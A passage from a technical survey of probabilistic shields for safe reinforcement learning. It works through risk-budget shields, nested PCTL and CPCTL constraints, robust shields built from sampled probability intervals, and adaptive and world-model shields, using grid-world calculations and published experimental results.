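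Pranger and Könighofer tested it on MiniGridSafe, their collection of small grid worlds with slippery tiles and moving opponents. In the first environment, an agent has to cross a slippery cliff next to lava. Depending on how a tile slopes, the agent slips north or south with probability 0.1. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 in the lava. They trained five agents with a threshold of 0.01, five with 0.001 and five without a shield.

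With either threshold, the shield made the agent keep some distance from the lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early in training and had only a few accidents. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it fell into the lava throughout training.

The few accidents are what one would expect from a limit on each action. Eleven moves that each add a risk of 0.01 bring the total above 0.1, as do 106 moves that each add 0.001. Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the specified threshold. They do so for each action's calculated risk, but the threshold doesn't limit the total risk over a whole run or over all of training.

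In the second environment, the agent has to reach a goal without being caught by a patrolling opponent. The threshold was 0, and the model treated the opponent as an adversary that always makes the worst possible move, so the shield was in effect a classical one. The shielded agent soon learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid it, and its reward stayed low.

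### Calculating risks while the agent runs

All these shields require calculating the risk of every action in every state before training starts. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of moving agents, so the calculation soon becomes too large. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) calculate the risks while the agent is running, and only for decisions that it is about to face.

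In one example, a service robot moves through a building full of corridors. Once it enters a corridor, it has nothing to decide until it reaches the other end. The shield uses this time to build a small model that covers every way the other robots might move in the meantime, plus a fixed number of steps after the next decision. When the robot reaches the end of the corridor, the shield blocks the directions that are too risky under either the relative or the absolute rule. If another robot makes a choice while the first is still in the corridor, the shield can update its results if there is time.

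The short horizon is partly deliberate, since risks and small errors in the model both add up over a long run. But it can also make the shield miss dangers further ahead. In the version of our grid where the agent can't turn back after a safe first move to the right, its only remaining move may end in lava. A shield that looks one move ahead calculates no risk for entering the cell between S and G, while one that looks two moves ahead calculates a risk of 0.1. Könighofer and colleagues recommend a horizon longer than the distance between any two neighbouring decision points.

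They point out that their calculation is optimistic because it assumes the agent will act as safely as possible later. A stricter shield could instead assume the most dangerous behaviour. Without a horizon, such a shield would be useless on the original grid. With a threshold of 0.1, it would reject every move except the two that lead into G, because after any other move the agent could still move back and forth until it falls.

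The method also has no upper limit on its computing time, so the robot must be able to wait if the results aren't ready. It suits tasks with long gaps between decisions and would probably not work if the robot had to decide at every step.

In Könighofer and colleagues' tests on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, agents performed better during training with the shield in every case. Once the shield was removed, however, the final policies of shielded agents were less safe in most experiments than those of agents trained without a shield, even when the shielded agents had received a penalty for every blocked action. They conclude that their shield has to stay in place after training. Carr and colleagues had more success with gradual removal.

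## Shields that carry a risk budget

The optimistic and pessimistic shields in the previous section rely on assumptions about what the agent would have done on the paths it didn't take. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid these assumptions by having the agent state in advance how much risk it may take on each path. Every state has an allowance, which is the maximum permitted probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. With each action, the agent divides this allowance among the possible next states, and the shield checks the division.

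### Dividing the allowance

A state of the extended model is a pair (s, q) of an ordinary state and an allowance. On the example grid with a risk limit of 0.1, the agent starts in (S, 0.1). It then chooses two things: a probability v(a) for each ordinary action a, and an allowance α(s′) for each possible next state s′. The shield admits the choice if

Σ_a v(a) Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) α(s′) ≤ q, and α(s′) ≥ m(s′) for every next state s′,

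where m(s′) is the minimal risk of s′. The first condition keeps the average of the new allowances within the present one. The second rules out an allowance so small that no policy could respect it. Lava has a minimal risk of 1, so it always takes an allowance of 1, and this is how the chance of a fall uses up the budget.

Suppose the agent in S goes right with probability x and up otherwise. Let b be the allowance it assigns to the cell between S and G, and c the allowance for the cell above S. The first condition becomes

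x(0.1 × 1 + 0.9b) + (1 − x)c ≤ 0.1.

To go right again from the cell between S and G, the agent needs an allowance of at least 0.1 there, because that move ends in lava with probability 0.1. The long route needs no allowance. With b = 0.1 and c = 0, the condition is 0.19x ≤ 0.1, so the agent may take the short route with probability at most 0.526. The linear program for constrained MDPs found the policy that uses this maximum, with an expected return of 0.597.

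The table shows this and other choices, including the three policies from the previous section that toss a fair coin in S. Policy A takes the short route on heads and the long one on tails. Policy B makes one slippery move whether the coin lands heads or tails. Policy C acts like A on heads and like B on tails.

| Plan in S | Allowance between S and G | Allowance above S | Average | Admitted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
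| Go right once, turn back, take the long route | 0 | not needed | 0.1 | yes |
| Always take the short route | 0.1 | not needed | 0.19 | no |
| Short route with probability 0.526, otherwise long route | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | yes |
| Policy A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.095 | yes |
| Policy B | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | yes |
| Policy C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.145 | no |

The first row is for an agent whose policy is to shuttle across the slippery floor. Its first trip uses the whole allowance, so the agent returns to S with an allowance of 0. From then on, the shield permits only "up" in S.

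The allowance also serves as memory, so the policy does not need to count steps. The machine from the section on constrained MDPs earns 1 per step at high speed and 0.5 at low speed, but breaks down with probability 0.05 after each fast step. If it starts with an allowance of 0.1 and survives a fast step, the remaining allowance q′ must satisfy 0.05 + 0.95q′ ≤ 0.1, so it is at most 0.053. After a second fast step, 0.003 is left, which is enough to choose high speed with probability 0.055 on the third. The allowance is then used up, and the machine stays at low speed. This policy's return is 5.52, slightly higher than the 5.51 from running fast for exactly two steps.

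### Why the minimal risk needs an upper bound

The shield needs the minimal risk of every state, at least approximately. The usual method is value iteration, which gives unsafe states the value 1 and all others 0, then repeatedly replaces each safe state's value with the lowest expected value of the next state under any action. The values rise towards the minimal risks, so stopping early leaves some values too low.

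This can trap the agent. On the grid with a wall above S, the agent must begin with a slippery move, and the minimal risk of S is 0.19, so no policy can meet a limit of 0.1. After one round of value iteration, however, S has the value 0.1. The cell between S and G still has the value 0, because the agent can go left from there to S, which had the value 0 before the round. A shield that uses these values accepts the limit of 0.1 and lets the agent go right with an allowance of 0 for the next cell. In that cell, going right needs an allowance of 0.1. Going left does too, because S now has the value 0.1, and the shield therefore can't admit any action.

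Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore use values β(s) that lie between the minimal risk and a small ε above it. They also require every state s to have an action for which the average of β over the next states is at most β(s). An agent whose allowance is at least β(s) then always has an admissible choice, because it can take this action and give each next state s′ the allowance β(s′).

Several algorithms calculate such bounds. In their experiments, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues used interval iteration, which runs a second sequence of values downwards from 1. The program must first find the states where the agent can stay safe forever and set them to 0, because otherwise the values might never fall. On the grid with the wall above S, only G and the other cells beyond the slippery floor get 0. After one round from above, the cell between S and G has the value 0.1 and S still has 1.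 After the second, S has 0.19. If the program stopped after the first round, the shield would reject a limit that some policy could meet, but it would never accept an unachievable one.

### Safety and optimality

By the safety theorem, an agent that starts with an allowance of p has a probability of at most p of ever reaching an unsafe state. This holds for every policy that chooses its actions from the extended state alone.

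The proof shows by induction on n that from any safe state with allowance q, the probability of reaching an unsafe state within n moves is at most q. For n = 0, this probability is 0. If the claim holds for n moves, it also holds for n + 1. After the first move, the agent is either in an unsafe state, which has an allowance of 1, or in a safe state from which the risk over the remaining n moves is at most the new allowance. The average of these allowances is at most q, so the risk over all n + 1 moves is too. Letting n go to infinity gives the theorem.

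This argument holds for any policy, good or bad, so the limit applies from the first training episode. The dual algorithm for constrained MDPs took the short route in each of its first eight rounds, with a risk of 0.19. An untrained policy in the extended model may favor the short route just as strongly, but it can take it in at most 52.6 percent of runs. Individual training runs may still end in lava, as with the zero-violation learners for constrained MDPs.

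The shield also allows the best policy within the limit. For any policy that respects the limit, the agent can assign to each next state exactly the risk that the policy would have from there. These numbers average to the policy's present risk and are never below the minimal risk, so the shield admits them. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if β equals the minimal risk, the best policy in the extended model is also the best among all policies within the limit. In the extended model, this policy needs no further memory and makes a single choice in each state, although that choice may be a mixture of ordinary actions.

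With an approximate β, the return approaches the optimum as the error in β shrinks, provided some policy has a risk strictly below the limit. The grid with a wall above S shows why this condition matters. With a limit of exactly 0.19, the safest policy is permitted, but if β overestimates the risk of S at all, the agent can't start.

Both theorems assume known safety dynamics, the transition probabilities of everything that affects safety. The agent can learn the rewards and the rest of the environment from experience. If the real slip probability on the example grid were 0.2 instead of 0.1, the mixture that the shield allows would end in lava with probability 0.189, almost twice the limit. The model-free method in *ProSh* (2025) replaces the known dynamics with a learned "backup critic". Its guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and its theory covers only deterministic environments.

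Unlike the linear program for constrained MDPs, the risk-budget shield can be computed without the rewards. It requires only the minimal risks, which value iteration can calculate for much larger models. Any standard learning algorithm can then maximize reward under the shield.

### Why the impossibility theorem doesn't apply

Heck and colleagues proved that in some models, a shield that knows a policy only from the agent's choices along a single path cannot both make every policy safe and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their theorem does not cover the risk-budget shield, which seems to do both.

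In the extended model, the division also gives the shield the amount of risk the agent plans to take on the other paths. In the two-room example with a limit of 0.5, the agent must assign allowances to both rooms before it is randomly sent to one. It can give room 1 an allowance of 1 and room 2 an allowance of 0, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. To take the risky action in both rooms, it would need an allowance of 1 for each, and the shield rejects that division at the start. On the example grid, the same check admits policies A and B and rejects C.

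The agent therefore has to learn inside the extended model. A designer can't attach this shield to an existing agent that outputs only ordinary actions without adding another source for the allowances. Heck and colleagues' shields can filter such an agent's actions.

### Learning to divide the budget

The extended model has infinitely many states because the allowance can be any number from the minimal risk to 1. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore train a neural network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that updates the policy in small steps.

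Such a network needs a fixed number of options, but the number of admissible mixtures varies with the allowance and the division. The agent therefore names two actions in order of preference. If the first fits within the allowance, the agent takes it. If only the second fits, the agent mixes the two, using the first as often as the allowance permits. An agent in S that names "right" and then "up", with allowances of 0.1 and 0 for the cells they lead to, gets the mixture with 52.6 percent short routes. If neither action fits, the software uses an average of the admissible mixtures.

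### Comparison with Lagrangian learners

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared shielded PPO with ordinary PPO and two constrained learners: PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a penalty with an adjustable multiplier, and Achiam and colleagues' CPO. The table lists the environments and, for Pac-Man, the number of states that matter for safety.

| Environment | States | Risk limit per episode | Training steps |
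|---|---|---|---|
| Colour bomb, 9×9 grid | 81 | 0.05 | 25,000 |
| Colour bomb, 15×15 grid | 900 | 0.05 | 100,000 |
| Bridge crossing, 20×20 grid, two versions | 400 | 0.01 | 200,000 |
| Pac-Man, 15×19 grid | over 100,000 | 0.01 | 500,000 |
| Media streaming | 462 | 0.001 | 25,000 |

In the colour bomb grids, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching certain coloured zones and must avoid bombs. Each move goes in a random wrong direction with probability 0.1. In the larger grid, the rewarding zones also change position. In bridge crossing, the agent must get past lava, and its moves go wrong with probability 0.04.

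Shielded PPO stayed within the risk limit in every environment, during and after training. In the four grids with bombs or lava, its return reached or nearly reached the maximum of 1. It usually learned slightly more slowly than ordinary PPO. The difference was large only in bridge crossing, where the unshielded agent immediately learned to walk straight towards the goal, while the shielded agent had to discover the bridge in one version and a way around the lava in the other. It still needed no more than 100,000 steps in any environment.

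CPO and PPO-Lagrangian seemed to learn the constraint, but their rewards were significantly lower than those of shielded PPO in all the environments, and neither optimised the reward in every one. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues suggest that these algorithms converge slowly when the limit is very strict. The training settings support this explanation. The constrained learners updated their policies after every 2,048 steps, and an episode of bridge crossing can last 600 steps. One update may therefore rest on as few as three complete episodes, which give very little evidence of whether the risk is above or below 1 percent. The shield gets the risk from its model instead of estimating it from episodes.

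Hamel-De le Court and colleagues then raised the limit to 0.5 and gave the constrained learners, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, larger batches of 20,000 steps. Both learners still failed to converge within a million steps in bridge crossing and the larger colour bomb grid. In the smaller colour bomb grid and media streaming, CPO found the optimal policy and roughly respected the limit, but took much longer than shielded PPO. PPO-Lagrangian failed in both of these environments. These results average only three runs, instead of the usual ten.

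The shielded agent had an advantage in this comparison because only it had access to the safety dynamics. The comparison shows how much this knowledge helps, but not how a constrained learner would have performed with it.

In the last two environments, the state must record more than a position. The Pac-Man agent collects coins and avoids one ghost. As in Jansen and colleagues' shield, the calculation of minimal risks leaves out the coins. In media streaming, the agent fills a buffer of 20 data packets at a fast or a slow rate and loses 1 for each step the buffer is empty. It may use the fast rate in at most half of an episode's 40 steps, and the probability of breaking this rule must not exceed 0.001. A counter in the state turns the rule into a set of unsafe states, much as an automaton would for a safety formula.

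### Limits on the risk along the way

A limit on total risk applies only to the start of a run, so it doesn't restrict how dangerous the agent's situation may become later. Under the policy that takes the short route with probability 0.526, every run that survives the first slippery move faces another risk of 0.1, although the agent could have turned back.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can restrict this. In PCTL, "P≥0.95(always not lava)" is true in a state if the agent avoids lava from there with probability at least 0.95. Since the formula is true or false of a state, just as a label is, it can appear inside another formula:

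P≥0.9(always P≥0.95(always not lava)).

This means that, with probability at least 0.9, the agent never reaches a situation where its remaining risk exceeds 0.05. Both probabilities refer to the same policy, so the remaining risk between S and G is the risk of what the agent will actually do there, not the minimal risk of 0.

On the example grid, the mixture with 52.6 percent short routes violates this formula because its risk in S is already 0.1. Suppose the agent always continues to G if it goes right in S and survives. Every run that starts to the right then enters a forbidden situation, because the agent either falls immediately or reaches the cell between S and G with a remaining risk of 0.1. The agent can therefore start to the right in at most 10 percent of runs, which lowers its expected return from 0.597 to 0.544. Its total risk is then only 0.019, so the formula is much stricter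 here than a limit of 0.1 on the whole run.

In *SC2*, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues interpret the situations with poor prospects in such formulas as those where a human might need to take over. The outer probability limits how often this happens.

The policy with the lowest total risk can violate a nested formula. *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025) gives an example in which both thresholds are 7/12. This policy avoids the bad states with probability 3/4, but it violates the formula because half of its runs pass through a situation where the chance of staying safe is below 7/12. Another policy satisfies the formula because it avoids such situations with probability 2/3.

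### The logic CPCTL

Finding a policy for an arbitrary PCTL formula is very hard. If policies may use randomness and the whole history, nobody knows whether an algorithm exists, and for some slightly richer logics there is none. Ohlmann and colleagues therefore define a smaller logic, continuing PCTL or CPCTL. Its formulas may use labels, negated labels, "and", and nested probability thresholds. They can combine several limits, such as a risk of at most 0.1 for lava and at most 0.01 for collisions.

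CPCTL's only operator for time is a weak form of "until", which requires a condition to hold either forever or up to and including the moment when a second condition becomes true. This can express "always" but not "eventually", so CPCTL can't require the agent to reach G. It also has no "next", and no "or" between formulas. Ohlmann and colleagues prove that some CPCTL formulas are not equivalent to any PCTL formula without nesting.

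They also give an algorithm that finds a suitable policy whenever some policy satisfies the formula with all its thresholds raised slightly. If no policy satisfies the formula, the algorithm never terminates.

The algorithm was tested on a 7×7 grid with a central wall and dangerous edges. The ground on the left becomes very slippery towards the edge, while the ground on the right is moderately slippery throughout. The aim was to maximise the probability of never being in a situation where the chance of avoiding danger falls below 0.6. The best policy takes the right-hand corridor, where the total risk is higher but the robot is less likely to get into a high-risk situation.

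### From one allowance to several promises

SC2 extends the risk-budget shield to CPCTL. The agent carries a counter for every part of the formula that has a probability threshold, and a truth value for every part that is true or false of a state. Each counter is the minimum probability with which the agent commits to satisfying its part of the formula, so it measures safety, whereas the allowance in the original shield measured risk. The agent chooses the probabilities of its ordinary actions, and it also chooses new counters for every combination of an action and a next state.

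The shield checks three things:

- A threshold formula counts as true only if its counter is at least as high as the threshold.
- While an "always" formula is in force, its counter is at most the average of the new counters. If the condition inside "always" is false, the counter is 0.
- Some policy can keep all the new promises together in the next state.

For the nested formula on the grid, the inner counter u records the promised probability of avoiding lava, and the outer counter w records the promised probability of avoiding situations where the remaining risk is above 0.05. The agent needs u ≥ 0.95 and w ≥ 0.9 in S. If it plans to cross the floor, u is 0.9 between S and G. This is below 0.95, so the inner formula is false there and w is 0. Both counters are 0 in lava and 1 on the long route. In S, the checks therefore give u ≤ 1 − 0.19x and w ≤ 1 − x. The second bound limits x to 0.1,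 as before.

The shield can no longer store a single minimal risk for each state, because the agent may have to give up one promise to keep another. It needs a set of combinations of promises that the agent can keep together. From each combination, the agent must have a choice that leads only to combinations in the set, so that it never gets stuck.

Ohlmann and colleagues' algorithm starts with promises the agent is certain to keep and adds others built from them. Each combination is achievable as soon as the algorithm adds it. A combination that lies between two achievable ones may not be achievable, because a small change in an inner counter can make a threshold formula false. In their tests on grids, the boundary of the achievable set is therefore stepped, and the algorithm can't save work by interpolating between neighbouring points.

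Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy the shield admits satisfies the formula, and that the best admitted policy is as good as any policy that satisfies it. The second result requires the set to contain every achievable combination. They also prove that an agent can pick randomly among admissible choices without violating its guarantees. This matters during training because PPO explores by sampling its choices from a neural network's output.

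If the sampled choice fails the checks, the software mixes it with one known to be admissible, in proportions that make the result pass. The extension also needs more memory and computation than the original shield. Each added threshold formula brings another counter, which makes the achievable set harder to calculate and requires the network to output more numbers at every step. SC2 still requires the safety dynamics to be known.

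The experiments used the 15×15 colour bomb grid, two versions of Pac-Man and media streaming. In each, the agent had to avoid situations with a remaining risk above 0.4, with probability at least 0.5 in one set of runs and 0.9 in the other. The larger Pac-Man grid again had more than 100,000 states with the coins left out. All the experiments ran on a laptop processor. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues plot the reward during training for both thresholds, averaged over three runs, or five for the larger Pac-Man grid. They don't compare SC2 with any other method, since they know of none that optimises reward under such formulas with a guarantee during training. They rely on the theorems for safety and don't report measured violation rates, so the experiments test whether the agent can learn under these constraints but don't check whether the model behind the guarantee is right.

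## Shields when the environment's probabilities are unknown

The risk-budget shield keeps the agent within its risk limit of 0.1 only if the probability of slipping is already known. Reinforcement learning is mostly used where such probabilities are unknown, and the agent can't measure this one without risking falls into the lava.

The data may also come from a simulator, old logs or a cheap copy of the robot. But a finite record gives only an approximate slip probability, and a shield that underestimates it allows too much risk. Suppose the record contains 100 slippery moves and the true slip probability is 0.1. In 45 percent of such records, fewer than ten moves end in a slip, and a shield that uses the observed frequency as the true probability then lets the risk exceed the limit. With eight slips, for example, the true risk rises to 0.124.

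### From samples to intervals

An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a range. Any probabilities that lie within these ranges and add up to 1 might be the true ones. A robust MDP generalizes this by giving each state and action an arbitrary set of possible distributions over the next state. We can treat both as a game in which the agent chooses an action and an adversary chooses the worst distribution in the set. This adversary is weaker than the one in a classical safety game, because it can choose only distributions that the data allow.

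Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the ranges with Hoeffding's inequality. After N recorded moves, the true probability of an outcome lies within

η = √( ln(2/δ) / 2N )

of its observed frequency, except with probability at most δ.

Suppose the record contains 1,000 slippery moves, of which 100 ended in lava, and the designer knows that both slippery cells behave alike. At 99 percent confidence, δ is 0.01 and η is 0.051, so the slip probability lies between 0.049 and 0.152. The shield has to use the upper end. The short route's risk is then 1 − 0.848², or 0.28, and a limit of 0.1 allows the agent to take it with probability 0.1/0.28 = 0.36. If the designer knew that the slip probability was 0.1, the agent could take the short route with probability 0.526.

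The table repeats the calculation for records of different sizes, each with exactly 10 percent slips.

| Recorded moves | Falls among them | Highest plausible slip probability | Permitted share of short routes | True risk | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.263 | 0.219 | 0.042 | 0.559 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.152 | 0.357 | 0.068 | 0.576 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.116 | 0.457 | 0.087 | 0.588 |
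| 100,000 | 10,000 | 0.105 | 0.502 | 0.095 | 0.594 |
| slip probability known | | 0.100 | 0.526 | 0.100 | 0.597 |

Halving the width of the interval takes four times as much data. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 moves results in another 900 falls and raises the expected return by only 0.012. This may be worthwhile in a simulator, but hardly on a real robot.

The guarantee now involves two probabilities. The limit of 0.1 applies to the runs of a policy. The 99 percent confidence applies to the record, so at most one record in a hundred gives an interval that misses the true slip probability. If the designer has such a record, the shield may be too permissive in every run, and more runs with the same shield don't average out the error.

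When a model has many uncertain transitions, all their intervals must be correct, so the designer divides the permitted error δ among them. If the two slippery cells might have different slip probabilities, the grid has four uncertain transitions, and each gets δ/4. If 1,000 moves are recorded for each cell and 10 percent are slips, the upper bound on the slip probability rises to 0.158 and the permitted share falls to 0.34.

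### A shield for the worst case

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* extends the risk-budget shield to robust MDPs. The agent still divides its allowance among the possible next states, but the shield calculates the average with the worst probabilities in each set. If 𝒫(s, a) is the set for action a in state s, the condition becomes

Σ_a v(a) max_{P ∈ 𝒫(s, a)} Σ_{s′} P(s′) α(s′) ≤ q.

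The allowance for each next state must also be at least that state's minimal risk against the adversary. The requirement can be any LTL safety formula, which an automaton tracks in the usual product. Every policy that the shield admits respects the limit for all probabilities in the sets. If the minimal risks against the adversary are exact, the shield also admits a policy that is optimal among those that are safe for all these probabilities.

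A program first samples every action in every state of a simulator, then builds the intervals and the shield from these samples, and only then starts training the agent. The limit therefore holds from the first training episode, with the chosen confidence. The shield does not protect the sampling, so all the falls that occur while the program measures the floor happen in the simulator.

The paper uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, which come directly from the binomial distribution and are often narrower than Hoeffding's. For 100 slips in 1,000 moves at 99 percent confidence, the upper bound on the slip probability is about 0.127, compared with 0.152 using Hoeffding's, so the agent could take the short route with probability 0.42.

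Samples alone can't show that an outcome is impossible. If the agent has gone up from S 1,000 times without ending in lava, the upper bound on the probability of lava is still about 0.005. If staying in G also had a positive upper bound, the adversary could eventually send the agent from G into the lava, and no policy could meet any limit below 1 on the probability of reaching lava. The designer therefore has to know either which transitions exist or a lower bound on the probability of every transition that exists, as a PAC guarantee requires.

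A shield may also be impossible to build at first, even though a safe policy exists. On the grid with a wall above S, the agent has to cross the slippery floor and its minimal risk is 0.19, so a limit of 0.2 is achievable. But the worst-case risk meets this limit only if the upper bound on the slip probability is below 0.1056. Establishing such a bound with Hoeffding's inequality takes about 85,000 recorded moves, including 8,500 falls.

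Experiments on two versions each of media streaming, the colour bomb grid and Pac-Man showed the same effect. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action, with an overall confidence of 95 percent. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, the smallest samples gave intervals too wide for any shield. With more data, the robust shields met the required safety level, and their returns approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. A shield based on point estimates often earned high rewards but frequently broke the safety limit with small and medium samples.

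These violation rates are much weaker evidence than the theorem. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so a single violation gives a rate of almost 7 percent, and the curves average only three training runs. The rates can reveal a badly unsafe shield, as they did for the one based on point estimates, but they can't confirm a limit of 1 percent.

### Learning from a fixed record

Sometimes the designer has no simulator, only a record of what an existing policy did. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns only from this record and doesn't act until the designer deploys the finished policy. The agent therefore causes no accidents while it learns, but some may have happened during data collection.

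Galesloot and colleagues build an interval MDP from the recorded data and use it to construct a shield that restricts the learner. They assume that the designer knows which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible. The shield allows an action if, even under the worst transition probabilities within the intervals, the agent can still have a probability above 1 − θ of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state. They prove that, with the chosen confidence, every action the shield allows also meets this threshold in the real environment.

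Like the thresholds of earlier probabilistic shields, this limits the risk of each decision, not of the whole run. With θ = 0.2 and the record of 1,000 slippery moves, the shield on the original grid allows both moves to the right, although together they have a worst-case risk of 0.28. Galesloot and colleagues ignore past risk to keep the calculation manageable.

One approach combines the shield with safe policy improvement, a family of methods that try to improve on the policy that collected the data. One such method, SPIBB, copies the old policy wherever the data contain too few examples of an action. This is sensible only if the old policy was safe, so the shielded version first removes forbidden actions from the old policy and divides their probability equally among the allowed ones.

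Galesloot and colleagues ran experiments on randomly generated MDPs, a boat near a waterfall, a frozen lake with holes, and a Pac-Man maze with about 118,000 states. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times and reported the average return over all runs and over the worst ten. Shielding helped most when data were scarce. In Pac-Man, the average return of the worst ten runs with a shield was higher than the average return of all runs without one, at every dataset size. On the frozen lake with small datasets, the shielded agent avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal, like the agent that paces next to S.

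In some benchmarks, the shielded version of the old policy got worse as the amount of data grew. More data narrows the intervals, so more actions fall within the fixed threshold θ, including some that are fairly risky. The experiments measure safety mainly through returns, since unsafe states carry negative rewards. They therefore compare methods but don't directly test the threshold.

### Relearning the shield during training

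Without a simulator or recorded data, a designer has to let the agent collect data as it learns. In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible. The agent counts how often each one occurs, and after every 1,000 episodes a program recalculates the probability intervals and builds a new shield.

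Their shield also limits the risk of each decision. By default, it allows an action if the agent can then stay safe for 100 steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action qualifies, it allows the safest one and any others within one percentage point of it.

A cautious shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data needed to relax it. Suppose the slip probability on our grid is only 0.01, so both slippery moves meet the threshold. The shield starts with no information about the floor, so it blocks both moves. The agent takes the long route and never makes a slippery move, so the shield gets no new data and keeps blocking them.

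Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores. In 5 percent of its moves, the agent picks at random from all available actions, so it goes right in S about 25 times in 1,000 episodes. If it slips in 1 percent of these moves, Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1,660 of them, or about 66,000 episodes, to establish with 99 percent confidence that the slip probability is below 0.05. Because this exploration bypasses the shield, nothing guarantees safety during training, even when the intervals are correct.

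An optimistic shield solves the exploration problem by using the most favorable probabilities in each interval. It allows the slippery moves from the start and blocks them only when the data show they are too risky. If the true slip probability is 0.1, gathering enough data to block them takes about 1,060 moves and 106 falls.

The default estimator in the experiments, called linearly updating intervals, narrows its intervals much faster than Hoeffding's inequality but gives no statistical guarantee. With the paper's default settings and a starting interval of almost 0 to 1, 100 slips in 1,000 moves give an interval from 0.099 to 0.109 for the slip probability. The number of slips varies so much between records that, when the true probability is 0.1, intervals computed this way contain it for only about 40 percent of records of this size.

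Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations in five environments and repeated each run 100 times. They calculated the violation probabilities of the final policies with a model checker that had access to the true model, so small samples don't affect these numbers. The table shows two of the environments. In "gravity", the agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, and in "crossroads" it chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding but dangerous one.

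| Training | Gravity: return | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Crossroads: return | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 30.35 | 99.2% | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Adaptive shield, default settings | 8.27 | about 4% | 5.12 | 0% |

In gravity, an agent with a shield that used the true probabilities got a return of 19.86, and 4.5 percent of its episodes were unsafe. With the adaptive shield, the agent was about as safe but got less than half that return.

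In a third environment, an aircraft must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. The final policies there were unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, although the threshold was 5 percent. The threshold applies to single decisions rather than to whole episodes, and often no available action met it, so the shield had to fall back on the safest one.

Cautious intervals didn't always lead to safer policies. The agent collects the most data on the route it already uses, so the intervals there become narrow and the route looks safe. A better route that the agent has rarely tried still has wide intervals, so it looks dangerous. In the aircraft task, the cautious shield could therefore keep the agent on a mediocre route.

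The results also depended on settings that a designer would have to guess. In the crossroads task, with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the agent took the dangerous road and had an accident in 40.1 percent of episodes. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road. In the gravity task, updating the shield every 250 episodes gave no accidents but a return of −2.32, while updating it every 2,000 gave a return of 12.92 and 8.2 percent unsafe episodes. In the aircraft task, however, less frequent updates were safer.

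### When nobody knows the possible transitions

Two earlier approaches don't require the designer to know which transitions exist. In *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments*, Waga, Castellano and colleagues (2022) learn an automaton from the agent's experience. Their program arranges all recorded sequences of actions and observations in a tree and merges points from which the same actions have had the same results. It then solves a safety game on the merged automaton, as for a classical shield, and repeats the process regularly during training.

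Merging lets the shield block some actions before they have harmed the agent. If the agent on our grid slips into the lava while moving right from S, the shield blocks that move from then on. If the program has merged S with the next cell because the two have looked alike so far, the shield also blocks the second slippery move, although the agent has never fallen there. A mistaken merge can make the shield block harmless actions in the same way, so Waga and colleagues merge two points only if a long enough sequence supports it.

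The shield treats actions the agent has never tried as safe, because otherwise it would prevent exploration. The agent must therefore make some mistakes before the shield can stop them. The theorem guarantees safety only once the learned automaton covers everything the environment can do, and the agent can't tell when it does. The method also assumes that the shield can observe every random event. On the grid, it would have to register a slip as a separate event, so that the next cell is certain once the shield knows whether the agent slipped.

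Waga and colleagues removed unobservable randomness from seven benchmarks and ran each one 30 times. In a car racing task, dynamic shielding reduced the number of training episodes with undesired behaviour by about 77 percent. In a small grid with a second robot, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623, and the best controllers were safe in 73 percent of test episodes, compared with 80 percent without a shield. This is probably because the merged automaton also blocked useful moves.

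In *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2023) replace the automaton with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what the agent will observe next. They use DreamerV3, which can learn from video game images. The designer supplies only labels indicating whether the agent's current state is safe. Before each move, the shield simulates many possible futures in the world model. If too many contain a violation, a backup policy trained to avoid violations takes over.

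These simulations follow the agent's current policy, so the shield may allow a move at one point in training and block it at another. On our grid, with a threshold of 0.1, the shield intervenes in S if the agent's policy is to take the short route, because the risk is then 0.19. If the policy were to turn back after the first move, the risk would be 0.1 and the shield would allow the agent to go right.

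Goodall and Belardinelli prove that a shield can estimate the risk over the next n steps to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, by simulating at least (2/ε²) ln(2/δ) futures. The proof assumes that the model's transition probabilities are within ε/n of the true ones in every state. For an error of 0.05 at 99 percent confidence, about 4,240 simulated futures are enough.

The condition on the model is much harder to meet. Over six moves on the grid, the slip probability in the model may be wrong by at most 0.0083. By Hoeffding's inequality, measuring it that precisely at 99 percent confidence would take about 38,000 slippery moves and 3,800 falls. The condition is even harder to check for a neural network that predicts images. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that their approach loses the strict guarantees of classical shields. In their experiments on a small set of Atari games,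 the shielded agent committed significantly fewer violations during training than other safety-aware learners and scored much higher in some games.

### A backup policy with a budget for each step

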